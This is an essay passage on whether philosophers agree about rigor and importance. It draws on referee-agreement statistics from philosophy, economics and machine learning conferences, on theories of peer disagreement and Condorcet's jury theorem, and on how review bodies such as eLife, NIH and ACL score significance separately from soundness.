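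Philosophers also agree about where the best work appears. In a poll of philosophy journals reported by Philosorapters (2011), the *Philosophical Review* beat every other journal in head-to-head votes, including the *Journal of Philosophy* by 275 to 125 and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* by 386 to 65. Some contests between lower-ranked journals were nearly tied. The *Philosophical Review*'s majorities are large by the standards of the PhilPapers surveys, but philosophers can know a journal's reputation, like a department's, without reading much of its work.

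### Referees at philosophy journals

Referees have normally read the paper, and at many journals they don't know who wrote it. If two of these referees independently reach the same verdict, the author's reputation can't explain their agreement. Referee reports are therefore much better evidence about shared standards than a ranking of departments.

Published rates of agreement between philosophy referees are hard to find. Lee and Schunn, who surveyed the editors of philosophy journals, note that there is a vast literature on peer review in other fields but that "philosophy has been notably excluded." The most promising source is *Ergo*, a philosophy journal whose managing editor, Jonathan Weisberg, has analyzed its records. Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017) reports from his analysis that women who refereed for *Ergo* recommended rejection or major revisions more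 often than men did, and that editors followed men's and women's recommendations equally often. These figures measure how severe referees are on average, not whether they agree about which papers are better. Two equally severe referees could disagree about every paper.

A simple count of how often *Ergo*'s referees agree would also be hard to interpret. Ergo's *Peer Review Policy* gives an area editor the first look at each submission, and the journal can reject a paper after one negative report. The papers that get two reports are therefore mostly ones that an editor thought worth refereeing and whose first report was not negative. Everyone might agree about the hopeless papers, but these would never reach a second referee, so the measured agreement would be too low.

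Philosophers don't seem to expect referees to agree. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), Richard Yetter Chappell worries that referees too often recommend rejection merely because they can think of objections. He would have them say how cogent the central arguments are, and then whether they expect most other experts to agree. The second question would be pointless if philosophers' judgments of cogency nearly always matched. Chappell evidently thinks many referees lack Schwarz's care in keeping their opinion of a theory out of their decision about the paper.

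In the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophy Journal Horror Stories (updated)*, the philosopher Matt Weiner recalls that one referee called his paper's thesis "quite trivial", while another referee for the same journal gave what Weiner took to be an argument that the thesis was false or at least needed more support. He made small additions and sent the paper to another journal, which accepted it without revisions. People tell stories like this because they are striking, so they can't show how often referees disagree. It also isn't clear that these two disagreed about Weiner's competence, since one questioned whether the thesis was worth stating and the other whether it was true or well supported.

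Researchers could test directly whether philosophers agree about who does competent work. They would collect unpublished papers on both sides of several disputes, remove the authors' names, and give each paper to several philosophers with different views and training, who would rate its rigor and separately say whether they accept its conclusion. The claim that philosophers agree would gain real support if one-boxers and two-boxers gave the same papers high marks for rigor, and would be much less appealing if they preferred the papers they agreed with. Without a study like this, the claim rests mainly on testimony.

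### How often referees agree in other fields

Referees in other fields do not agree very often either. Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel (2010) combined 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies of journal peer review. According to the summary in *Reviewer Archetypes*, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, slightly below the 0.2 of the invented referees who agreed on 70 papers in 100. Measures based on correlations between referees' scores averaged 0.34.

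Referees in economics and finance often disagree about individual papers, even though Lamont found strong consensus among economists. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer cite a study of eight prominent journals in these fields. When one referee recommended inviting a revision, another was only marginally more likely than usual to do the same. At a major finance conference, the correlation between referees' recommendations was 0.28. Machine learning is similar. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.36 between pairs of reviewers at ICLR 2023, a leading conference that received 3,798 papers that year. At CCN, a computational neuroscience conference where the community did the reviewing, it was 0.16.

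Reviewers may agree more at some journals. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* examined 529 pairs of reviewers at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, which also published the study.

Most of these studies compare individual referees. The organizers of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, have twice compared whole committees. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees reached decisions on 166 papers:

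| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed about 39%, so kappa was about 0.33. This is better than chance, but a paper that the first committee accepted had only a 50% probability of acceptance by the second. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

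The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. As in 2014, rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Reviewing was therefore fairly arbitrary in both years and had not become noticeably more so.

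If philosophy referees had a kappa of 0.2, then, that would be normal for referees. It wouldn't show that they lack shared standards, since economists seem to have shared standards and their referees barely agree. A recommendation to publish depends on more than rigor. Two economists can find the same derivation correct and still disagree about whether it is important. Equally good referees may also notice different mistakes.

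Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that referees can share criteria and reasonably disagree about how to interpret and apply them, and that a low kappa does not distinguish this from carelessness. Wray (2025) also argues that critics of peer review have made too much of low agreement. Mathematicians agree about proofs better than anyone, but *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that kappa, calculated from referees' reports, could not detect whether mathematics is special in this way. If so, we should not expect kappa to detect agreement about rigor in philosophy either.

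However, a rejected author may not care whether her referees disagreed for good reasons. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* simulates several systems of editors and reviewers and finds that none of them does much to reduce the effect of luck in which reviewers a paper gets. More reviewers would help. With a correlation of 0.36 between individual reviewers, the formula for averages gives a correlation of about 0.69 between the average ratings of two randomly chosen groups of four. But averaging reduces only the errors that reviewers make independently, and The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* notes that they may share prejudices. A journal that sends a paper to four people with the same training may therefore get more consistent verdicts that are no better.

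### What philosophers say about their colleagues

Philosophers give mixed testimony about whether they share standards. One of the clearest claims of shared standards comes from a commenter on Leiter Reports who had worked in both analytic and continental philosophy, the two main traditions of Western philosophy. The commenter writes that analytic philosophers have "shared standards of relevance and argument", and so "we actually get somewhere in our debates." In continental philosophy, which descends mainly from French and German thinkers of the last two centuries, the commenter found little consensus about either problems or approaches, and calls the result "an intellectual disaster".

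The commenter may not be impartial about a tradition they left. A philosopher who had moved in the other direction might say that analytic philosophers agree so well because they have stopped asking interesting questions. Still, the commenter had experience of both traditions, which few philosophers have.

The contrary testimony comes from within the analytic mainstream. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, argued online that philosophers underestimate how difficult philosophy is, and asked whether any had turned to studying philosophical method because their problems proved too hard. An academic philosopher replied that few switch entirely, but that many become more interested in method as they gain experience and "start noticing deep disagreements about the quality of different kinds of work." The philosopher had recently written about the methods of one such area, the philosophy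 of mathematical practice.

This is one person's impression, and Lamont's historians show that people who disagree about approaches can still recognize good craft. The philosopher was talking about "kinds of work", so perhaps two colleagues who disagree about the value of, say, case studies of working mathematicians could agree about which case studies are careful. But the philosopher connects the disagreements with experience. Graduate students learn what good philosophy looks like from a few teachers, and may assume for years that everyone learned the same thing. If so, the impression of shared standards would be strongest among philosophers who have had the least chance to test it.

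The disagreement is most obvious between the two traditions. BJPS Review of Books' *Neil Levy, Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* discusses a book in which the philosopher Neil Levy contrasts their practices. It compares an obscure French passage on the "trace", a term of Jacques Derrida's, with an equally obscure sentence from an analytic paper on metaphysics: "Could the grounds's grounding the grounded ground the grounded?" Most analytic philosophers would assume that the second has a precise meaning that a specialist could explain. Many would not assume the same of Derrida's writing, while his admirers might trust his writing and doubt the analytic sentence.

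Levy, in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, thinks it is rational to let things like a paper's author and place of publication affect how good it seems. A reader who knows that several expert referees have accepted a difficult sentence has some reason to think it makes sense. But if she then agrees with others who think highly of the paper, her judgment adds little to theirs, because it is partly based on theirs. This is a further reason to prefer blind judgments of unpublished work when measuring agreement.

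Nearly all the evidence for shared standards comes from the analytic side of this divide. Healy (2002) notes in *Philosophical Gourmet* that the Gourmet Report has always focused mainly on analytic philosophy. The commenter on Leiter's blog was also praising analytic philosophers specifically. Analytic philosophers may well agree about who among them is competent, but part of this agreement could come from how they decide who counts as one of them. Bias about philosophical approach seems to have had a large effect on what *Mind*, a leading British journal, published under G. E. Moore and later Gilbert Ryle. If editors turn away people with different standards, the people who remain will agree more, and they may sincerely take this as a sign that their standards are right.

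## What agreement on rigor shows about truth

Even if someone ran the missing experiment and philosophers on every side of a dispute gave the same papers high marks for rigor, their agreement would not show how many of those papers are right.

### A ceiling on true conclusions

Suppose experts on a question split 40%, 35% and 25% among three incompatible answers. The three camps are equally competent, and their work is equally rigorous. Only one answer can be true, so at most 40% of the rigorous papers reach a true conclusion, and only 25% do if the smallest camp is right.

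Trusting the larger camps more only slightly raises the share of papers a reader should expect to be right. If she gives each answer one chance in three, that share is a third. If she instead gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the experts, it is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5%.

The argument assumes that one of the three answers is right, and that each camp's share of the papers matches its share of the experts. If all three answers are wrong, so is every paper. If the smallest camp wrote 60% of the papers, at most 60% of the papers could be right. The argument also assumes that the answers exclude one another, but many philosophers who responded to the PhilPapers survey endorsed more than one theory of ethics.

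The ceiling applies only to papers that defend one of the three answers, and many papers attempt something easier, such as showing that a rival answer is false. Suppose that every paper rejects one of its author's two rival answers, chosen at random, and that the largest camp is right. Then all of that camp's papers and half of the others reach true conclusions, so 40% + 30% = 70% of papers do, even though the experts are as divided as before. This may be why the successful arguments that philosophers suggested to Chalmers were mostly arguments against specific views.

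In *Scepticism about Philosophy*, Brennan (2010) imagines someone who is agnostic about most philosophical questions and wants to avoid false beliefs as much as she wants to gain true ones. He concludes from philosophers' disagreements that she has no good reason to take up philosophy, since she would probably end up with false beliefs.

Richard Yetter Chappell, discussing Brennan's argument in *unreliable philosophy* (2012), asks whether there is any better alternative to doing philosophy as well as we can, and whether philosophy as a whole is the right thing to assess. It would be odd for a logician to lose confidence in a proof because ethicists disagree about lying. But any camp, even one that is losing an argument, can claim that its own methods are the reliable ones.

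Olson, in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, points out that disputes usually take place within a larger agreement. The followers of John Rawls and Robert Nozick have argued for about fifty years over how far a just state may redistribute wealth, but both groups accept liberal democracy and think of citizens as free and equal individuals. The ceiling doesn't apply to these shared beliefs, because neither group disputes them. However, it is hard to say how much evidence this agreement provides that the beliefs are true. Olson notes that agreement among Stalinist scientists under pressure from the state should not have made anyone more confident that they were right.

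### How rigor can still be evidence

Rigor is evidence of truth if correct papers are rigorous more often than incorrect ones. Suppose 40% of the papers on some question reach a true conclusion, and 60% of the correct papers and 50% of the incorrect ones are rigorous. Out of 1,000 papers, 240 of the 400 correct ones and 300 of the 600 incorrect ones are rigorous. Learning that a paper is rigorous therefore raises the probability that it is correct from 40% to about 44% (240 out of 540). Learning that it is not rigorous lowers the probability to about 35% (160 out of 460).

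The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two rates:

odds after learning that the paper is rigorous = odds before × (rate among correct papers / rate among incorrect papers)

Here the odds start at 2 to 3 and the ratio is 1.2, so the odds become 4 to 5. If the two rates were equal, the probability would stay at 40% even if nearly every paper were rigorous. The ratio would have to exceed 1.5 to make a conclusion more likely true than false. In mathematics the ratio is far higher. If 90% of true claims but only 1% of false ones came with a proof that survived checking, a checked proof would raise the probability from 40% to about 98%.

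The ceiling argument assumed that the three camps were equally rigorous, so the ratio was 1 whichever was right. Someone who thinks rigor leads to truth will reject that assumption. She could expect the correct camp to write slightly better papers, because its members have fewer awkward facts to explain away. But a popular false view might be better defended than an unpopular true one, because more people have worked on defending it.

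Rigorous papers from one camp add less evidence together than they would if they were independent, because they tend to share a crucial premise, and if it is false, all their arguments fail. Ten independent papers for the same conclusion, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise its probability from 40% to about 80%. Ten papers that share a premise would raise it less, and we would also have to count the other camps' rigorous papers.

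Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, gives reasons to expect the ratio to be close to 1, at least in metaphysics. Metaphysicians often choose between theories by asking which is simpler or explains more. Scientists do this too, but they have some evidence that it works, because theories chosen this way have gone on to make better predictions. Metaphysical theories don't make predictions that could provide such evidence. Beebee takes this point from the philosopher of science James Ladyman. She assumes something similar is true in the rest of philosophy, but admits that this is a big assumption.

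Metaphysicians can also agree about all the merits of a theory and disagree about whether to believe it. Beebee's example is a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis in which a character called Argle argues that holes are material objects and another, Bargle, disagrees. By the end, they agree that Argle's theory is clear and economical but conflicts with common sense. They still disagree about whether its strengths outweigh that conflict. Each could write a flawless paper setting out the theory's strengths and weaknesses, and a referee could approve both papers without learning whether holes are material objects.

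### Fields where the answers arrive

Nobody can measure the two rates in philosophy, because that would require a list of the correct answers. In psychology and economics, researchers can come close by repeating published experiments and checking whether they get the same results.

Before several large replication projects, researchers asked experts to forecast which findings would replicate. The experts answered surveys and traded in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if the finding replicates, so its price can be read as a probability. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings, about half of which replicated. Market prices were on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings. If the markets were equally accurate for findings that replicated and those that didn't, a price above 50% was 73/27, or about 2.7, times as likely for the first group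 as for the second. That is enough to raise a 40% probability of replication to about 64%. The average survey answers correlated with the outcomes nearly as strongly as market prices did, so the experts mostly had this information before they began to trade.

Experts who read a paper can therefore tell something about whether its result is real. But they were not judging rigor alone, since they could also consider how believable the result was. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) asked people without a doctorate in psychology to make similar forecasts about 27 studies. Those who read only a plain description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told the strength of the statistical evidence were right 67% of the time. So laypeople can make somewhat accurate forecasts by judging whether a claim sounds plausible, and they do better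 when they also know how strong the evidence is.

These results don't carry over to philosophy very well. The strength of statistical evidence is a part of rigor that anyone can see in a paper, and philosophy papers contain nothing like it. A successful replication shows only that the effect is real. The original explanation of the effect may still be wrong, and that explanation is the part of the paper that most resembles philosophy.

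Intelligence reports are a closer comparison, because they consist largely of argument and events sometimes show whether they were right. American agencies tightened their standards of reasoning after the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) asked 15 raters to apply these standards to 64 reports on hypothetical problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but ratings averaged over several raters were reliable, as expected from the formula for averages in the discussion of department rankings. The study did not test whether the better-argued reports were more accurate, and a reliable average could measure something that has little to do with accuracy, such as clear prose.

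### When agreement would indicate truth

Perhaps a large group of philosophers could be trusted even if no single paper could. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) examines this idea using a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers. If the members vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

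The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong.

Voters are not independent if they copy one another. If 99 people believe something only because the hundredth does, the group's unanimous vote is worth no more than one opinion. Smith doesn't think philosophers copy one another this way, because they influence each other through arguments that each of them assesses, and they can't publish papers that merely agree with a famous colleague. Mathematical work on the theorem also shows that the result can still hold when there are a few opinion leaders, since their influence has the same effect as making the group smaller.

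Her worry is about the other condition, usually called competence. Smith distinguishes competence in this sense, the probability of getting the right answer, from skill. Philosophers may have all the creativity and logical ability that good philosophy requires and still be wrong more often than right, because skilled people can use their skill to defend false claims. If philosophers agree on who is competent, they are agreeing about skill rather than the accuracy the theorem requires.

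Smith doubts philosophers' accuracy because of myside bias, the tendency to search for and evaluate evidence in a way that favors what one already believes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Intelligent people seem to be about as prone to this bias as anyone else, although most of the evidence comes from university students.

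With a bias like this, people tend to keep the answer they started with, whether it is right or wrong, so the group's accuracy depends largely on its members' initial beliefs. Smith thinks philosophers may do well on a question such as whether the external world exists, because most of them probably started with the right belief. But we can't tell whether they were equally lucky on other questions without already knowing the answers.

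The experiment also gives reason for caution about judgments of rigor. Participants judged how well a study supported its conclusion, much as a referee does, and their judgments followed their opinions. If philosophers from opposing camps agreed that a paper was rigorous, that would be more impressive, because at least one camp would be agreeing against its own bias.

Besides bias, the order in which philosophers consider cases could make their judgments inaccurate. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also changed which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse. In a second study, published in 2015, the researchers encouraged some participants to stop and consider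 different ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues were no less affected.

Even if a philosopher reasons rigorously from such a verdict, her conclusion may depend on the order in which she saw the examples. It isn't clear how many arguments this affects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose cases where they expected an order effect, whereas Bourget and Chalmers checked their whole survey and found very few such effects.

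Smith concludes that we usually have no good reason to think philosophers meet the competence condition, and so agreement among them gives us no reason to believe what they agree on. The second claim doesn't seem to follow from the first. Suppose I think there is a 60% chance that philosophers are each right 55% of the time on some question, and a 40% chance that they are each right 45% of the time. Then I should think that the majority of a very large group has about a 60% chance of being right, which gives me some reason, though not much, to side with the majority. I would have no reason to side with them only if I thought philosophers were at least as likely to be worse than chance as better.

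Agreement may also be worth more on some questions than on others. Many people arrive at university with strong feelings about God, but hardly anyone does about the rules of modal logic. Smith therefore suggests that philosophers are less biased about abstract questions and about narrow ones, whose answers have few consequences for anything else. But she also cites G. A. Cohen's observation that he and most of his fellow students at Oxford accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction, while most people of his generation who studied at Harvard did not. Nobody has feelings about that distinction before studying philosophy, so the students probably picked up their opinions from their departments. This also suggests that philosophers are less independent than Smith supposes.

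Scientists have the same biases, but Smith thinks these biases do less damage in science because scientists agree more about what counts as evidence, and because new data can eventually overturn a mistaken majority view. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, kept revising their theory to fit new experiments until the revisions became too implausible.

### Judging competence apart from conclusions

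In the philosophy of disagreement, an epistemic peer is someone whose opinion on a question ought to count as much as one's own, because they are equally well informed about it and equally good at reasoning about it. The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, including the tip. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed that each was right equally often. Almost everyone thinks the first friend should now be much less confident in $43.

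Under Christensen's independence principle, she must decide how much weight her friend's opinion deserves without relying on the reasoning that led her to $43. She therefore can't argue that the answer is $43, so her friend has made a mistake and the disagreement is nothing to worry about. Without such a rule, a layperson could dismiss a whole profession on the grounds that its members had all got the answer wrong.

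Thomas Kelly objects that the principle seems to make the original evidence irrelevant. He imagines two peers whose evidence supports only 20% confidence in some claim. One becomes 70% confident and the other 90%, so they compromise on 80%. They now agree, but they are as wrong as before. Christensen accepts that their final opinion is unreasonable, but replies that the principle covers only how they should respond to each other's opinion and cannot repair earlier mistakes. This seems right, and it means that we can learn little from agreement reached by compromise about what the evidence supports.

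Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. If I am 92% sure of something and an equally reliable friend has independently become 91% sure of it, Christensen thinks I should become more than 92% sure, because her judgment is an independent check on mine.

If an expert can apply the independence principle, she can assess an opponent's competence without first deciding who is right. But in philosophy it isn't clear how much she has to set aside. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the view that we should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as our own. Otherwise, Elga argues, I could conclude that I am a better judge than an adviser just by noting how often we disagree and counting each case as probably her mistake. He denies that this view forces us to give up our controversial opinions, because he thinks people in messy disputes rarely count their opponents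 as peers.

In Elga's example, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she thinks Beth is also mistaken about many related questions, such as what gives a being moral status. So she has grounds to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion before she considers it. The two friends in the restaurant have no such grounds, because they don't have rival views about arithmetic.

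The more questions Ann sets aside, the less she has left to judge Beth by. This is a problem for the reply that Ann should also set aside the related questions because Beth disputes them too. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen on this point and argues that nobody can assess a peer impartially.

Elga's argument is about whether Beth is likely to be right, so Ann can accept it and still admire how carefully Beth reasons. This fits the claim that philosophers agree on who does competent work, since two camps could agree on that despite a long list of disputes. But they could do so only by ignoring each other's conclusions, and an outsider can't use a judgment that ignores conclusions to decide which camp to believe. If they took the conclusions into account, each camp would be judging accuracy as well as skill, and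 they would stop agreeing.

The friends in the restaurant can avoid this problem because a calculator has given each of them a track record that doesn't depend on what the other thinks.

### Researchers judged by other researchers

Ruby, who writes online about alignment research, describes two ways to find out whether research is good. One is to use it and see whether it works. The other is to see whether researchers agree that it is good, giving more weight to respected researchers, who earn that respect by doing work that other respected researchers think is good. Ruby calls the second way "eigen-evaluation", after the eigenvectors of linear algebra, which Google used to rank web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages.

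Ruby thinks alignment researchers who work on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, can use only the second method, because nobody has yet had to align such a system. They can observe that an experiment worked, but they can only predict whether it will help with the final goal. Ruby thinks eigen-evaluation may be the best method available, provided that people contribute their own judgments and don't just defer to whoever is popular.

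A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose four researchers each start with some respect and, in each round, pass all of it to the people whose work they admire. Ann and Bob admire only each other, and so do Carl and Dana. If Ann and Bob start with 40% of the respect each and Carl and Dana with 10% each, those figures never change, however good or bad anyone's work is. Now suppose Carl gives a tenth of his admiration to Ann, who still admires only Bob. Each round then moves some respect from Carl and Dana to Ann and Bob, until Ann and Bob have all of it, because Carl gave the other pair some credit and they gave none back.

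In real fields, people do change their minds about whose work is good. One reader objected to Ruby that consensus needn't involve respect at all. If a roomful of people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads, some will make mistakes, but anyone who doubts the majority can ask to see the working and be convinced by it. Eventually everyone agrees on 1,541 without having to defer to anyone. Ruby granted this for arithmetic but doubted that it extends to alignment research. The reader thought alignment researchers should be settling disagreements in exactly this way, and that a field that relies mostly on reputation has gone wrong.

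Both of them could be right. Asking to see a paper's reasoning can settle whether its steps are valid, but not whether a disputed premise is true, so reputation can have more influence on whether people accept the premise.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a more pessimistic version of this in an online discussion. He thinks some people are good at seeing which ideas are plausible before there is decisive evidence, and others are not. In the sciences, the first group can keep collecting evidence until the second has to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such way to settle an argument, so bad ideas survive. It never becomes common knowledge that the people who hold these ideas are bad philosophers, so they can be promoted and hire others like themselves.

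Byrnes offers this as a rough generalization, and it doesn't show that philosophy departments are full of bad philosophers. The same process would preserve good judgment in a department that started with it. Either way, the members would agree about who was competent, so outsiders have trouble telling shared skill from shared taste.

### Understanding as the aim of philosophy

All of this counts against philosophers only if they are supposed to find true answers. In *Understanding philosophy*, Hannon and Nguyen (2022) concede that philosophy is an unreliable way to discover the truth about philosophical questions, but argue that its primary intellectual aim is understanding. Someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts are connected, can explain it in her own words, and can work out what would follow if things were different. She can do much of this even if some of her beliefs about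 the subject are false.

Their evidence is how philosophers behave. David Lewis observed that when a department is hiring, nobody argues that a candidate should rank high because she is right on many important questions. Teachers give top marks to an excellent essay defending utilitarianism and to an equally good one against it, although at least one of the essays defends a false conclusion. Lewis himself believed that countless other possible worlds exist as concretely as ours does. Most philosophers find this incredible, yet in a 2015 poll they ranked him fourth among the most important English-language philosophers of the second half of the twentieth century.

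Hannon and Nguyen also imagine a guru known to be infallible about philosophy. Most of us would take a physicist's word that black holes exist, but a philosopher who simply copied down the guru's answers would seem to be missing the point. Hannon and Nguyen think this is because she would have knowledge without understanding.

If they are right, that explains how philosophers can admire work whose conclusions they reject. A rigorous paper shows what follows from its premises and which objections it can survive, and a reader can learn this without accepting the premises. Many philosophers would welcome the idea, since understanding was the most popular answer to the 2020 survey's question about the aim of philosophy.

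The behavior has other explanations, though. A teacher might ignore whether a student's conclusion is true because it would be unfair to penalize her for disagreeing with the teacher, or because the exercise is meant to practice arguing. A hiring committee might ignore whether a candidate's conclusions are true because its members want colleagues who will challenge them. Hannon and Nguyen find such explanations too piecemeal, since understanding explains everything at once. But a single explanation isn't always better than several, and activities as different as marking essays and hiring colleagues may have different explanations.

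Chalmers grants that understanding is worth having but thinks that settling for it lowers philosophers' sights. A false theory also may not provide understanding. If a coherent system of connected beliefs were enough, astrologers would understand the planets. Hannon and Nguyen reply in part that scientists use falsehoods too. No real gas is an "ideal gas", for example, but physicists use the idea to understand how real gases behave. They can do this because they have measured real gases and know roughly how far the ideal departs from them. Philosophers have no comparable way to find out how far a theory of free will departs from the truth.

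Rigor may therefore be enough for someone who wants to understand a dispute, but it is not enough for the engineer who wanted to know whether her software agents should take one box or two. She could understand the best paper on each side perfectly and still not know which kind of agent to build.

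## Agreement on importance

The engineer cares which answer to Newcomb's problem is right because she has agents to build. Most people don't care, and they could reasonably ask why anyone should pay for another paper on it. Several institutions now have reviewers judge importance separately from rigor, so we can check whether experts disagree more about importance than about rigor.

### How institutions score importance

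In the United Kingdom, panels of academics grade publications from every university, and the results help determine each university's public funding. In the Research Excellence Framework of 2021, they judged each publication on its originality, rigour and significance (its actual or potential influence on scholarship, policy or practice). The panelists combined the three judgments into a single grade, from four stars ("world-leading") down to one star or unclassified. A careful paper on a minor question could therefore have received the same two stars as a careless paper on a major one. The funding bodies don't publish grades for individual publications, so outsiders can't use them to study how far the panelists agreed.

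The biology journal *eLife* reports judgments of importance and rigor separately. Since 2023 it has published a short assessment with each paper it reviews, in which editors and reviewers use two fixed lists of terms to describe the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. A paper can have "important" findings and "incomplete" evidence. The reviewers discuss the assessment before it is published, so readers can't see how much they disagreed at first. Readers may also misunderstand the terms. In *An Empirical Appraisal of eLife's Assessment Vocabulary*, Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate imaginary studies described in the journal's terms. Only 20% of them rated the significance terms in the intended order, and 15% did so for the evidence terms.

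The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed how reviewers score grant proposals in 2025. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) describes the old system, in which reviewers scored a proposal's significance, innovation, investigator, approach and environment, and gave it an overall impact score. Reviewers now score the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and its rigor and feasibility, which replaces approach. They no longer score the applicants' expertise and resources, but only say whether these are sufficient. They still give an overall score.

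*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) explains that reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, score a paper's soundness, contribution and presentation and give it an overall rating from 1 to 10. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers* (2026) uses a similar form to prompt AI reviewers. A paper gets the lowest soundness score if its main claims are unsupported, technically flawed or contradicted by the evidence, and the highest if it is rigorous, well justified and thoroughly validated.

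The Association for Computational Linguistics went further at its 2023 conference, replacing the overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement (ACL, 2023). It told reviewers not to consider novelty or excitement when scoring soundness. The organizers wanted to accept every sound paper somewhere and reserve the limited places at the main conference for the exciting ones. They also wanted authors to focus their replies on soundness, because they thought authors could argue reasonably about it but would probably not convince reviewers that their research tastes were wrong.

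| Institution | Scale for importance | Scale for rigor |
|---|---|---|
| *eLife* | Significance: landmark, fundamental, important, valuable, useful | Strength of evidence: exceptional, compelling, convincing, solid, incomplete, inadequate |
| NIH | Importance of the research: 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) | Rigor and feasibility: 1 to 9 |
| ICLR | Contribution: 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | Soundness: 1 to 4 |
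| ACL 2023 | Excitement: 1 to 5, in half points | Soundness: 1 to 5 |

### Do reviewers agree more about rigor?

ACL's organizers hoped that soundness scores would be less noisy than a single overall score, because the question was more specific and the criteria more objective. Most people would probably also expect reviewers to agree more about soundness than about excitement. The organizers could check this on 3,847 papers, using three reviewers for each. The first three rows below give the share of papers that received three positive scores or three negative ones. The last row gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

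| | Soundness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, accepted papers | 77.3% | 37.1% |
| Agreement, rejected papers | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Agreement, all papers | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Alpha for the full scores, all papers | 0.318 | 0.311 |

ACL points to the first row, where agreement is about twice as high for soundness as for excitement, and concludes that asking more specific questions helps. But much of this agreement could be chance. Papers that several reviewers consider unsound rarely get accepted, so reviewers had called most accepted papers sound. If each reviewer had called a random 91% of them sound, all three would still have agreed about 75% of the time. For the rejected papers, agreement is higher on excitement. Alpha is nearly the same for both scores. It was also 0.318 at EMNLP 2022, a similar conference whose reviewers gave a single overall score, so splitting the score doesn't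 seem to have made reviewers more consistent.

The same thing happened in a study of the natural sciences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant. They agreed 85.8% of the time about correctness and only 59.9% about significance, but the kappas were 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. A kappa of 0.28 implies that two scientists would have agreed about correctness roughly 80% of the time by chance. However, judging criticisms of papers is not quite the same as judging the papers.

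Older data from NeurIPS also show little difference. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports how often two reviewers who scored the same two papers in 2016 put them in opposite orders. This disagreement rate ranged from 0.25 to 0.3 across criteria that included technical quality and potential impact. Random scoring would have given a rate of 0.5.

Evidence from grant reviewers gives the expectation at most slight support. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,156 applications to Canada's health research agency. It measured agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. In the second phase, reviewers judged the proposed research on five criteria. The correlation was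 highest for the research approach, at 0.23, so agreement was no higher for the research concept, the criterion closest to importance.

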